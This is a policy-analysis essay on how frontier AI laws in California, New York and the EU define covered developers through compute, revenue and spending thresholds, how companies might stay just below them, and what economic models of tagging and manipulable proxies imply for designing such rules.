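SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. This seems to exclude a small firm that lightly adjusts a very large open model, and the leaked federal draft may need a similar definition. New York's law uses the same wording, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

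The Commission chose a relative test because making a given change to a large model takes more compute than making it to a small one. It expects few modifications at present to use a third of the original model's compute. If the original developer keeps its compute figure secret and a modifier cannot learn or estimate it, the modifier must compare its own compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. In the example, the modifier's limit would drop from 5 × 10^25 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^24, and it would take on a provider's duties because the original developer kept the figure secret.

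The Commission's threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, is high compared with the compute needed to change a model's abilities. The reasoning training that greatly improved OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero would probably have fallen below it if outside companies had done the training. The Commission could still have treated those companies as providers, because the threshold is only indicative, but they could not have used the threshold to tell whether it would.

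### Distilled models, and what New York gave up

Distillation is harder to define, because the small model gets much of its ability from a parent model that it doesn't contain. Under the European guidelines, a developer that distils a model counts the compute used to train the small model and to generate the parent's non-public answers, but not the compute used to train the parent. If the counted compute is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the small model is below the threshold even if its parent took 2 × 10^26 to train.

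Another passage in the guidelines may narrow this gap. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from another. On one reading, a small model that a company distils from its own large model would therefore share the large model's duties, while one distilled by a rival would not.

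The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) dropped both the $100 million floor and the distillation clause.

Removing the cost floor widened the law's reach, because a model previously had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, only models trained with more than about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost enough. If the price halved every two years, the floor would have exempted models up to 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper, makes the same point about the floor in SB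 1047, but it puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP above $100 million, so by its estimate the floor would have had no effect at first.

The floor was well drafted in one respect, which was that developers had to value the compute in the final training run at average published cloud prices. A supplier's discount therefore could not bring a model below the floor.

Dropping the distillation clause reduced coverage, but by less than it seems, because the original duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. If a company spent $300 million on a large model and $8 million on distilling it, the original law would have required safety protocols for both models, whereas the amended one treats only the large model as a frontier model. A newcomer whose only spending was $8 million to distill a rival's model was outside the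 original law too.

The change from spending to revenue probably lost more. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the legislature first used spending because most AI developers don't yet have significant revenue. Cedar, the invented developer with a dangerous model and no customers, would have been a large developer under the original test if it had used more than 10^26 operations to train its model and spent more than $100 million on training compute. Under the amended test, it would not qualify until it had earned $500 million in revenue.

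The legislature also dropped a clause under which a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took on the developer's duties. The amended law defines developers by who trained the model, so a company that only buys a model does not count as its developer. Large developers must file a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but this is a weaker safeguard than moving the duties to the new owner.

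### Companies, dates and places

SB 53 counts all gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates, not only revenue from AI. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it. A laboratory with no sales is therefore a large developer if its parent company earns $3 billion from advertising. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. That depends on whether an investor has control, which the law does not define. A laboratory with several rich investors counts only its own revenue if none of them controls it.

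The affiliates clause combines affiliated companies' revenue but not their compute. New York goes further by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so two firms that train a model together can count as one developer. California's definitions include no such clause. In Europe, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and markets the model under its own name is the provider. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator. These rules make it harder to avoid duties by contracting out the training.

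Drafters have dealt with timing mainly by starting the duties early. SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold. European developers must estimate their compute before a large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is below that threshold, they must still monitor the model's total compute throughout its life. Splitting training into stages doesn't keep a model below the threshold, because later training by the same provider counts toward the same total.

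Two gaps in timing remain. California measures revenue over the preceding calendar year, so a company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 avoids the strictest duties until January 2028. The EU gave models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, so a developer with a model nearly ready that summer had a reason to release it early, even though doing so would not have improved safety.

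A developer can also keep a model out of a jurisdiction. European law applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company becomes the provider and is responsible for a model whose training it may know little about. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no territorial clause, and Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state.

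Withdrawing a model from a market protects local users from bad advice or faulty products, but not from a pathogen or cyberattack that someone prepares with the model elsewhere. An unreleased model can still be stolen or misused internally. California therefore requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The European guidelines also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when that use is essential to providing a service to customers.

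### Chips designed to fit an export limit

The clearest example of a company designing around a technical threshold is Nvidia's response to American export controls. Nvidia makes chips, so the case is not direct evidence of how model developers behave.

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security limited the chips that companies could sell to China without a licence. A chip needed a licence if its performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence.

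Nvidia only had to reduce either a chip's performance score or its connection speed. Within weeks it was offering the A800, which had the same performance score as the restricted chip but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a version of its newer H100 for China, which scored more than three times the performance limit but had slower connections. Nvidia stated publicly that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit, and it told investors that both chips were alternatives that needed no licence.

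Slower connections between chips matter when thousands of chips train one model, so the redesign slightly reduced what Chinese buyers could do. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) describes training it on 2,048 H800s, with software designed to work around the slower connections.

In October 2023, the Bureau dropped the test of data exchange from the rule, so a data-centre chip that scored 4,800 needed a licence however slow its connections were. It also added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists combining weaker chips in this way among the things export controls cannot detect by themselves. In a securities filing on the day the Bureau announced the changes, Nvidia listed the A800 and H800 among the products that now needed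 licences.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which analysts scored at 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the new rule began. The H20 had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed is valuable for running models, but the rule did not measure it. In April 2025, according to another Nvidia filing, the government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed.

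Nvidia had roughly $3 billion in quarterly sales at stake. It told investors in November 2023 that China and other affected destinations had recently provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue, which totalled $14.5 billion in the latest quarter. Officials could also see Nvidia's response easily, because a chip's specifications are public and anyone who buys one can test it. A training run leaves no such product for outsiders to measure.

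### Cheaper training without avoidance

A developer can fall below a threshold without trying to. The Commission's rule of thumb for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model is trained on. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek had good reason to use less compute regardless of European law, because its chips were scarce.

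Many routine techniques have the same effect. The Center for Data Innovation lists ways to get much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost, including quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, and pruning, which removes parts of the model. Developers would use both even if there were no regulation.

Economic reasoning can help tell the two apart. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of which runs stop at a notch, that a developer's income rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. A new method that makes every operation twice as productive then raises income by the same amount at any scale, so the most profitable run stays the same size. The developer would train a better model with the same compute. If it shrinks the run instead, something else has changed, such as the supply of chips, the cost of serving customers, the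 return on other kinds of training or the law. The assumption is rough, but under it, greater efficiency alone doesn't explain a model just below the threshold.

A developer's motive for staying below a threshold shouldn't decide whether the duties apply, though it matters to researchers measuring bunching and to courts setting penalties. A dangerous model that needs only 8 × 10^25 FLOP is equally dangerous whether its developer was saving money or avoiding California's rules. A clause aimed at deliberate avoidance would miss the model if its developer was only trying to save money.

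An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect them to match the performance of such a model in 2024. The second criterion would have covered the efficient model regardless of the developer's motive. But developers would have had to forecast test scores before training, and the criterion would have covered ever smaller runs as methods improved. Legislators replaced it with the $100 million cost floor, which, as the LawAI paper points out, narrowed the definition instead of widening it.

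### What developers would give up to escape

Current duties give the leading laboratories very little reason to shrink their models. If complying costs $1.5 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, roughly what The Future Society estimated, and income and costs behave as in the earlier calculation, only developers planning runs of up to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would stop at the American threshold of 10^26. Shrinking a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to the threshold would lower the MMLU-Pro score of a model that would otherwise score 50 percent by about one and a half points. A laboratory planning a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size Sacks attributes to leading models, would lose about $980 million by stopping at the threshold.

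The extra cost of complying may be lower still for the largest companies. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, so SB 53 partly requires what they were already doing. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue face only light duties after crossing the compute threshold. They must report serious safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, when they release a model, publish a short report covering items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

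New York reduced the incentive to avoid its law when it narrowed the law's coverage. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendments removed an annual independent audit and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban could have kept a developer from deploying a product at all, so developers would have had reason to spend far more to avoid it than to avoid paperwork.

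Estimates based on paperwork may still understate how much developers want to stay exempt. Spanish firms avoided closer inspection more than they avoided higher taxes, and AI developers may also expect today's light duties to become heavier. New York's office, for example, can add reporting requirements by regulation. It also divides its running costs among large developers, so each one that leaves the group raises the bill for the others.

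A leading laboratory would not give up a tenth of its compute to save $1.5 million, but that sum would easily cover legal advice on whether its synthetic data count as training or its largest investor counts as an affiliate. A developer with no European customers can exclude the EU from its market at almost no cost, but one that makes $200 million a year there would lose far more than it saved.

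## Using several proxies as tags

Lawmakers often use more than one proxy because a developer that can easily lower one may be unable to lower another. Economists first studied how to combine proxies in welfare policy. Governments usually support poor people through separate programs for groups such as the old, the unemployed and households headed by women. A single payment to everyone would be simpler and would treat people with equal incomes alike. Akerlof (1978), in *The economics of "tagging" as applied to the optimal income tax*, explained that separate programs let a government pay the needy more without taxing everyone heavily. They do this by using *tags*, traits such as age and employment status that officials can observe and that tend to go with need.

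Suppose the government pays everyone a grant equal to a share α of average income, and its other spending takes a share g. The flat tax rate needed to fund both is t = α + g. If only a share β of the population carries the tag and receives the grant, the rate is t = αβ + g. With a grant of 40 percent of average income, other spending of 15 percent and a tag that a fifth of people carry, the rate falls from 55 to 23 percent. Tagged people receive the same grant as before, and everyone keeps 77 cents of an extra dollar instead of 45, but poor people without the tag lose their grant.

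Tags also relax the limit on redistribution in the earlier example of two workers. Without tags, the government could take at most $700 from the abler worker, who would otherwise work half the week and collect the grant. If only the less able worker is tagged, the abler one can no longer get the grant by working less. The government can then charge the abler worker $1,000 regardless of earnings, which eliminates the $300 information rent.

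### Rationing inspections

A safety agency is limited by its supply of inspectors rather than money. With 40 inspection-weeks a year, it can spend 0.4 weeks (two working days) on each of 100 developers. The compute threshold in the earlier single-proxy example flagged 17 developers, 8 of them dangerous. If the agency inspects only those 17, each gets about 2.4 weeks.

Whether this is better depends on how much inspectors can find in the time they spend at each developer. Suppose inspectors who spend w weeks at a developer with a dangerous model find it with probability 1 − e^(−w). They would find an average of 3.3 of the 10 dangerous models if they spent two days at every developer, and 7.2 if they spent 2.4 weeks at each tagged developer. But a weak tag can be worse than none. If only 3 of the 17 tagged developers had dangerous models, inspectors would find an average of 2.7, fewer than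 with no tag, even though tagged developers would still be almost twice as likely as the average developer to have one.

The European Union faces this problem now. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. That is about two for each of the roughly eighteen models Epoch AI counted above 10^25 FLOP in May. If Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 is right and the unit does not grow, there will be three to nine models per person.

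### Good tags and the objections to them

A good tag correlates closely with the hidden type and is hard to change. Height is an extreme case, because it correlates with wages and nobody can change it to save tax. *The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl, 2009) calculates that under standard utilitarian assumptions, a tall American earning $50,000 should pay $4,500 more tax than a short one with the same income. The paper interprets this to mean either that governments should use far more personal traits to set taxes, or that the standard theory leaves out something people care about in a fair tax.

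Most people will prefer the second reading, and Alder can make the same complaint. It pays $20 million a year for duties that an equally harmless rival with a slightly smaller model avoids. The complaint has less force against a compute threshold than against a height tax, because compute helps produce the capability that worries regulators and developers choose how much to use, while height is only correlated with high wages. Companies also have a weaker claim than people to equal treatment for its own sake. Still, the $20 million is a real loss to Alder and gives its rival an unearned advantage.

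*Tagging and income taxation* (Cremer, Gahvari and Lozachmeur, 2008) points out that age is a fairer tag than height because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age group. A size threshold is fair in a similar sense, since any developer that grows past it takes on the same duties.

Tagging also produces errors in both directions. In Akerlof's model everyone with the tag is needy, so the only mistake is to overlook needy people who lack it. Later models, which Cremer and colleagues review, also allow for undeserving people with the tag. One of them, by Nicholas Stern, compares an ordinary income tax with taxes based on an error-prone assessment of people's skills. The income tax becomes the better choice as errors become more common and as society cares more about inequality, which increases the welfare loss from each error.

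A tag's errors can benefit high earners most, as they did in a simulation by Cremer and colleagues. They split American workers into a middle-aged group, which earns more on average, and a group of younger and older workers, then designed separate taxes to help the worst-off people in both. The worst-off gained $249 a year. In the favored group, workers near the bottom gained $585 and workers near the top gained $3,264, because the tag benefited high earners as well as low ones. Likewise, an exemption for small AI developers may help a dangerous one most, because it would otherwise have had the most to fix.

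An agency can limit the harm from missed developers by reserving some inspection time for untagged ones. If it spends 34 of its 40 weeks on the 17 tagged developers and one week on each of six others chosen at random, the expected number of dangerous models found falls only from 7.2 to 7.0, and the agency learns something about what its tag misses. The law can also treat the tag as a rebuttable presumption, so that developers tagged by mistake can contest it.

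The remaining objection is that people respond to tags. Just as some people might stay out of work to qualify for welfare, developers have a reason to shed a trait that brings safety duties. Regulators can accept this if shedding the trait makes a developer safer. For example, a rule that singles out models trained on biological sequences would lead some developers to leave those data out, and their models would probably be less useful for making a pathogen. Compute is a worse tag because a developer can often reduce it without making the model less dangerous.

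### Requiring both proxies or either

With two proxies, a rule can cover developers that exceed both thresholds or developers that exceed either. Suppose that each proxy flags a dangerous developer with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.1, as compute did in the single-proxy example, and that the errors are independent. On average, a "both" rule covers 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 of the 10 dangerous developers and 0.1 × 0.1 × 90 = 0.9 of the 90 harmless ones. An "either" rule misses a dangerous developer only if both proxies miss it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it covers 9.6 of the 10 on average. It also covers (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) × 90 = 17.1 of the harmless developers.

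These figures assume that developers don't change their proxies to avoid the rule. Let D be the cost of the duties, and let a and b be the costs of bringing each proxy below its threshold without reducing risk. A developer above both thresholds can escape a "both" rule by lowering one proxy, and will do so if the smaller of a and b is less than D. It has to lower both proxies to escape an "either" rule, which pays only if a + b is less than D. If lowering compute costs $15 million, lowering revenue costs $30 million and the duties cost $20 million, the developer escapes the "both" rule by lowering its compute and complies with the "either" rule.

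The table shows what happens if, for each proxy, a quarter of developers can lower it for less than $10 million and the rest would have to spend more than $20 million. Each proxy then catches a dangerous developer with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. As before, the costs are $180 million for each dangerous developer missed and $19.5 million for each harmless one caught. They exclude what developers spend on avoidance.

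| Rule | Dangerous caught (of 10) | Harmless caught (of 90) | Yearly cost of errors | Dangerous caught after avoidance | Cost after avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 8 | 9 | $536 million | 6 | $852 million |
| Both of two | 6.4 | 0.9 | $666 million | 3.6 | $1,162 million |
| Either of two | 9.6 | 17.1 | $405 million | 8.4 | $541 million |
| One, plus either of two others | 7.7 | 1.7 | $451 million | 5.0 | $912 million |

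The last rule has the same form as Anthropic's June framework, in which every covered developer must exceed a compute threshold. Before developers try to avoid the rule, it costs little more than the "either" rule and covers only a tenth as many harmless developers. Once they do, it performs worse than a single proxy, because a developer can escape the rule by lowering its compute, however much it earns or spends.

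The ranking also depends on how many developers are dangerous. If only 2 of the 100 were, the "both" rule would cost $149 million a year and the "either" rule $378 million, and "both" would still be cheaper even after accounting for avoidance. Most of the extra developers covered by the "either" rule would then be harmless. A legislator who thinks very few developers are dangerous can reasonably prefer "both" while knowing that some will evade it.

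Assuming that the proxies are independent is optimistic, because rich companies tend to have large training runs, large research budgets and large revenues. A second financial proxy therefore often flags the same firms as the first. If 90 percent of the dangerous developers and half of the harmless ones that one proxy flags also exceed the other's threshold, the "either" rule catches 8.8 dangerous developers instead of 9.6. Its cost before avoidance rises to $479 million, while the cost of the "both" rule falls to $592 million. A second proxy is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first, as a hacking test would if the first were a count of training operations.

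### How California and the EU combine proxies

California's strictest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. New York and Illinois also require both. Cedar has no sales, so it is exempt from these duties without having to do anything to avoid them.

Researchers can also use a "both" rule to work out where to look for bunching. In California, a developer earning $2 billion has much more reason to stop just below 10^26 FLOP than one earning $50 million, which would take on only the lighter duties by crossing the threshold. If only high-revenue developers' models cluster just below the threshold, the strict duties are a likely cause.

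The EU uses an "either" rule. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk, and so carries the heaviest duties, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission designates the model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it used less compute.

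The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The others are the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as biological sequences; its test results, autonomy and access to tools; its reach in the European market; and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. Passing that number does not by itself give the model systemic risk, because reach is only one of the criteria.

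Annex XIII therefore gives the Commission several tags but no formula for combining them. A developer cannot work out the easiest way to keep a model just outside the category, as it can with a published threshold, but it also cannot be sure that the model is outside. The Commission has given some guidance in an answer on AI agents, which says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

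The European rule also has a way to correct false positives. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer that notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. Alder could try this with its letter-writing model, though it would remain bound until the Commission agreed. If the Commission accepted this argument from half of the harmless developers in the invented example and from no dangerous ones, the yearly cost of the "either" rule before avoidance would fall from $405 million to $239 million. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

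A 20 percent chance of designation was enough to keep Birch above the threshold in the earlier example, but developers have little basis for estimating the real chance. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation by early December 2026. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions neither a list nor a designation. The members of the scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model took up their posts only in June and were still defining their initial work in late November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

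The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has started with milder tools. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the Office's first choice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission themselves, so it needs designation mainly for models below the threshold and models whose developers fail to notify it. Until the Commission designates a small dangerous model, a developer with one may well treat the chance of designation as close to zero.

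### Covering companies instead of models

Some critics of compute thresholds would make duties depend on the company instead of the model's properties. Ball, who criticised compute as a proxy in the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, proposes this with Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration, and they also discuss a test based on compute spending alone and rules that combine several tests.

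They argue that the definition of training compute will get harder to apply as the technology changes. If a model keeps learning after release, counting all its later operations will eventually make the law cover nearly everything, while counting none will leave out how the model improved. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, lawmakers have to decide whether the same duties apply to a smaller model built to that design, and to the next generation after it. A spending test avoids these questions.

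A second argument is that some dangers do not belong to any one model. A developer may let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It may also own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after shipping it.

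This argument is about what the duties should cover and doesn't settle which developers should have them. A law can use a model's compute as the trigger and still regulate the whole company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept as a sensible intermediate step. California's law already does this in part by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use as well as from the models they release.

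Spending does have an advantage as a trigger because developers would find it costly to cut their spending below $1 billion. If income responds to spending as it did to compute in the earlier calculation of who stops at a notch, duties costing $20 million would persuade developers to stay below the threshold only if they had planned to spend up to about 1.2 times that amount, compared with 1.85 times for training runs at 10^26 FLOP. Trimming one training run would also save too little to matter to most companies above the spending threshold.

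Relabelling is cheaper. A company that spends $1.1 billion on research could book $150 million of chip time as customer service, or divide its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, such as through the common-control tests in banking law. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Their answer is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for accounting, because a company that trains models and serves customers does use the same chips for both.

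A spending trigger could also discourage safety work. If research on safeguards counts toward the $1 billion, a developer just above the threshold can avoid regulation by cutting that research. If it does not count, the developer has a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. Mislabeling is probably the lesser problem, because auditors can challenge it, whereas they have no way to recover safety research that was never done.

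Frontier companies' budgets are growing so quickly that a spending threshold may need revising more often than Ball and Ramakrishnan expect. They think lawmakers would revise it less often than a compute threshold, since the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. That may be true of the companies, but by the Epoch AI estimates mentioned earlier, Anthropic now spends over twenty times as much on compute and infrastructure in a quarter as it did in all of 2023. Some of that goes to serving customers, but growth on this scale suggests that a fixed $1 billion threshold would soon cover many companies well behind the leaders.

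Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far below any such line. They reply that the most advanced developers would still need rules of their own, and that society should also prepare its infrastructure for attacks that use cheaper models. They admit they have no very good answer to how the law should treat the smaller developers. If Birch were small, it would escape any spending threshold high enough to spare start-ups, just as it would escape Anthropic's framework. A legislature that covered companies by their spending would therefore still need something like the EU's power of designation to reach Birch.

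## Weighting proxies that developers can manipulate

"Both" and "either" rules depend only on whether a developer is above or below each threshold. A regulator can instead let duties grow with a proxy, for example by requiring more days of outside testing as training compute rises. But the more steeply duties grow, the more reason developers have to manipulate the proxy. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) shows that the regulator should commit in advance to reacting less strongly than the data seem to justify.

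### How much weight to give one proxy

Let η measure how dangerous a developer's models are. The regulator wants duties as strict as η but sees only a proxy x, so it sets them at βx, where β is the weight it gives the proxy. Developers differ in gaming ability, a, which is how easily they can move x without changing η. Each one moves x in proportion to the weight:

x = η + βa.

The duties then miss the right level by β²a − (1 − β)η. If η and a are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

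(1 − β)² + β⁴.

Here (1 − β)² is the loss from reacting too little to real differences, and β⁴ is the loss from gaming. The loss from gaming grows quickly because a higher weight makes developers game more and also increases the effect of each unit of gaming on their duties.

Before any rule exists, nobody games the proxy, so x equals η and a weight of 1 fits the data perfectly. If the regulator adopts that weight, developers start gaming the proxy and the error is 1, the same as if the regulator had ignored the proxy and treated every developer alike. When the current weight is β, the weight that best fits the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²), so the regulator cuts the weight to 0.5. Developers then game less, x tracks η more closely, and the best fit rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.61. The weight eventually settles where β = 1/(1 + β²), or β + β³ = 1, which gives a weight of about 0.68 and an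 error of 0.318.

A regulator that can commit to a weight chooses β to minimize the error, taking developers' response into account. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives β + 2β³ = 1, so the weight is about 0.59 and the error is 0.289, 9 percent lower than without commitment.

| Weight β | Error because gaming spoils the data | Error from not making the best use of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
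| 1 (ignores gaming) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.68 (keeps adjusting to new data) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.59 (commits in advance) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0 (ignores the proxy) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the regulator's data, and a slightly lower weight uses that data almost as well. The lower weight also reduces gaming immediately, which improves the data.

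Manipulation makes a proxy less informative only when developers differ in their ability to manipulate it. If every developer understates its compute by 20 percent, the regulator can multiply all the figures by 1.25. If half of them understate it by 40 percent and the rest report it accurately, no single multiplier corrects all the figures.

Frankel and Kartik mostly consider people who want to look better, such as students taking an admissions test. AI developers facing safety duties want to look less capable, so for them x = η − βa. If danger and gaming ability are independent, the error is the same as before. But the two may well be correlated, because a laboratory with the best training methods can build a more dangerous model and use less compute to do it. A correlation between talent and gaming ability exaggerates real differences among students, but the equivalent correlation hides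 differences among developers because the most dangerous ones lower x the most. With a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.53 for a regulator that keeps adjusting and 0.43 for one that commits. The proxy is less informative than before under either approach, but commitment now reduces the error by 19 percent instead of 9.

Frankel and Kartik found an exception for a designer that values gaming ability itself, as a college might value skill at preparing for exams. Such a designer may do better by reacting more strongly to the score, because stronger incentives make the score reveal that skill. The exception doesn't carry over to AI, because skill at doing more with less compute may be a sign of danger but lowers x. Stronger incentives would therefore make the skilled developers look safer.

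The best weight depends on how much developers vary in their ability to game the proxy, and regulators have too few developers to estimate this well. If the standard deviation of gaming ability is 1, the best weight is 0.59 and the error is 0.29. If it is 2, the best weight is 0.42 and the error is 0.46. Using 0.59 when the standard deviation is 2 raises the error from 0.46 to 0.65, while using 0.42 when it is 1 raises the error only from 0.29 to 0.37. At least in this example, a regulator that is unsure should lean towards the lower weight. A regulator that worries more about false negatives can make every developer's duties stricter by the same amount, which gives no developer an extra reason to game the proxy.

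The argument so far assumes that developers respond only by disguising their models' capability. If they instead train weaker and safer models, as in Kaplow's analysis of exemptions, a higher weight on the proxy may be justified.

### Several proxies

The economist Ian Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extended this reasoning to scores that combine several manipulable features, such as the credit scores banks use. (He is not the Ball who wrote about entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan.)

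Suppose a regulator uses both training compute and research spending, and each equals the developer's danger plus an independent error of variance 1. Nobody can game spending, but gaming ability for compute has a standard deviation of 4. If the weights are b for compute and s for spending, the expected squared error is

(1 − b − s)² + b² + s² + 16b⁴.

| How the regulator sets the weights | Compute | Spending | Error |
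|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.531 |
| Drops compute | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Keeps adjusting to new data | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.390 |
| Commits in advance | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.385 |

Without gaming, equal weights would be best and the error would be 0.333. With gaming, equal weights are worse than leaving compute out altogether. A small weight on compute is better than either, because it adds information and gives developers little reason to distort it. In this example, nearly all of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming, and commitment adds very little. Ian Ball cites some evidence from outside theory, a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed with manipulation in mind outperformed one that ignored it.

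An agency that cannot bind itself may get part of the benefit if someone else calculates the score. In Ball's main model, an intermediary sees all the features and passes on only a single number. The intermediary gives some features less weight than the data would justify, to discourage distortion, and others more, so that the score is right on average. The decision-maker can't undo this without seeing the separate features. A technical institute could likewise give an enforcement office one risk score for each developer. But this works only if the office doesn't have the underlying figures, and the European AI Office can request them. The arrangement also fails with only one proxy, such as compute, because the office could work out its value from a score that rises steadily with it.

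Even elaborate rules gain little from a manipulable report when the ability to game it varies enormously. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies an employer who sees applicants' work history but must judge their other qualities from reports that AI can polish. As applicants' ability to polish these reports becomes more uneven, the best hiring rule of any kind comes close to using work history alone, once the burden on applicants is counted. The employer can capture most of the reports' remaining value by hiring the strongest applicants on their work history and letting some of the others compete through reports.

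An AI regulator could do something similar by using a proxy that is hard to fake to decide which developers are exempt, and letting some of the others submit test results. Europe's procedure for contesting the presumption of systemic risk works roughly this way. Qian and Yu assume, however, that an applicant's gaming ability is unrelated to its hidden quality, which is doubtful for AI laboratories.

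### Where to set a pass mark

Some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to approve a model for release. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test when the tested party can fake its result at a cost.

Suppose a regulator wants to approve models whose true safety score is at least 60 out of 100. Approval is worth $20 million to a developer, and faking costs $1 million a point, so a developer will fake up to 20 points. A pass mark of 60 would let through every model with a true score above 40, while raising it to 80 would limit approval to models with true scores of 60 or more. Developers with true scores between 60 and 80 would still fake the difference, which the regulator accepts because their models are safe enough. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification". It still wastes money, since a developer with a true score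 of 65 spends $15 million on faking to get a safe model approved.

If faking costs $0.4 million a point, a developer can afford to fake 50 points. Even with a pass mark of 100, every model with a true score above 50 can then get approved. Under the best test, a score of 100 guarantees approval, and each point below that lowers the chance by 2 percentage points, reaching zero at 50. An extra point raises the expected value of approval by $0.4 million, the same amount it costs to fake, so unsafe developers gain nothing by faking. Models with true scores between 50 and 60 get approved 10 percent of the time on average, rather than always, as they would with the pass mark. This assumes that indifferent developers do what the regulator prefers, and that making a model look less safe is cheap.

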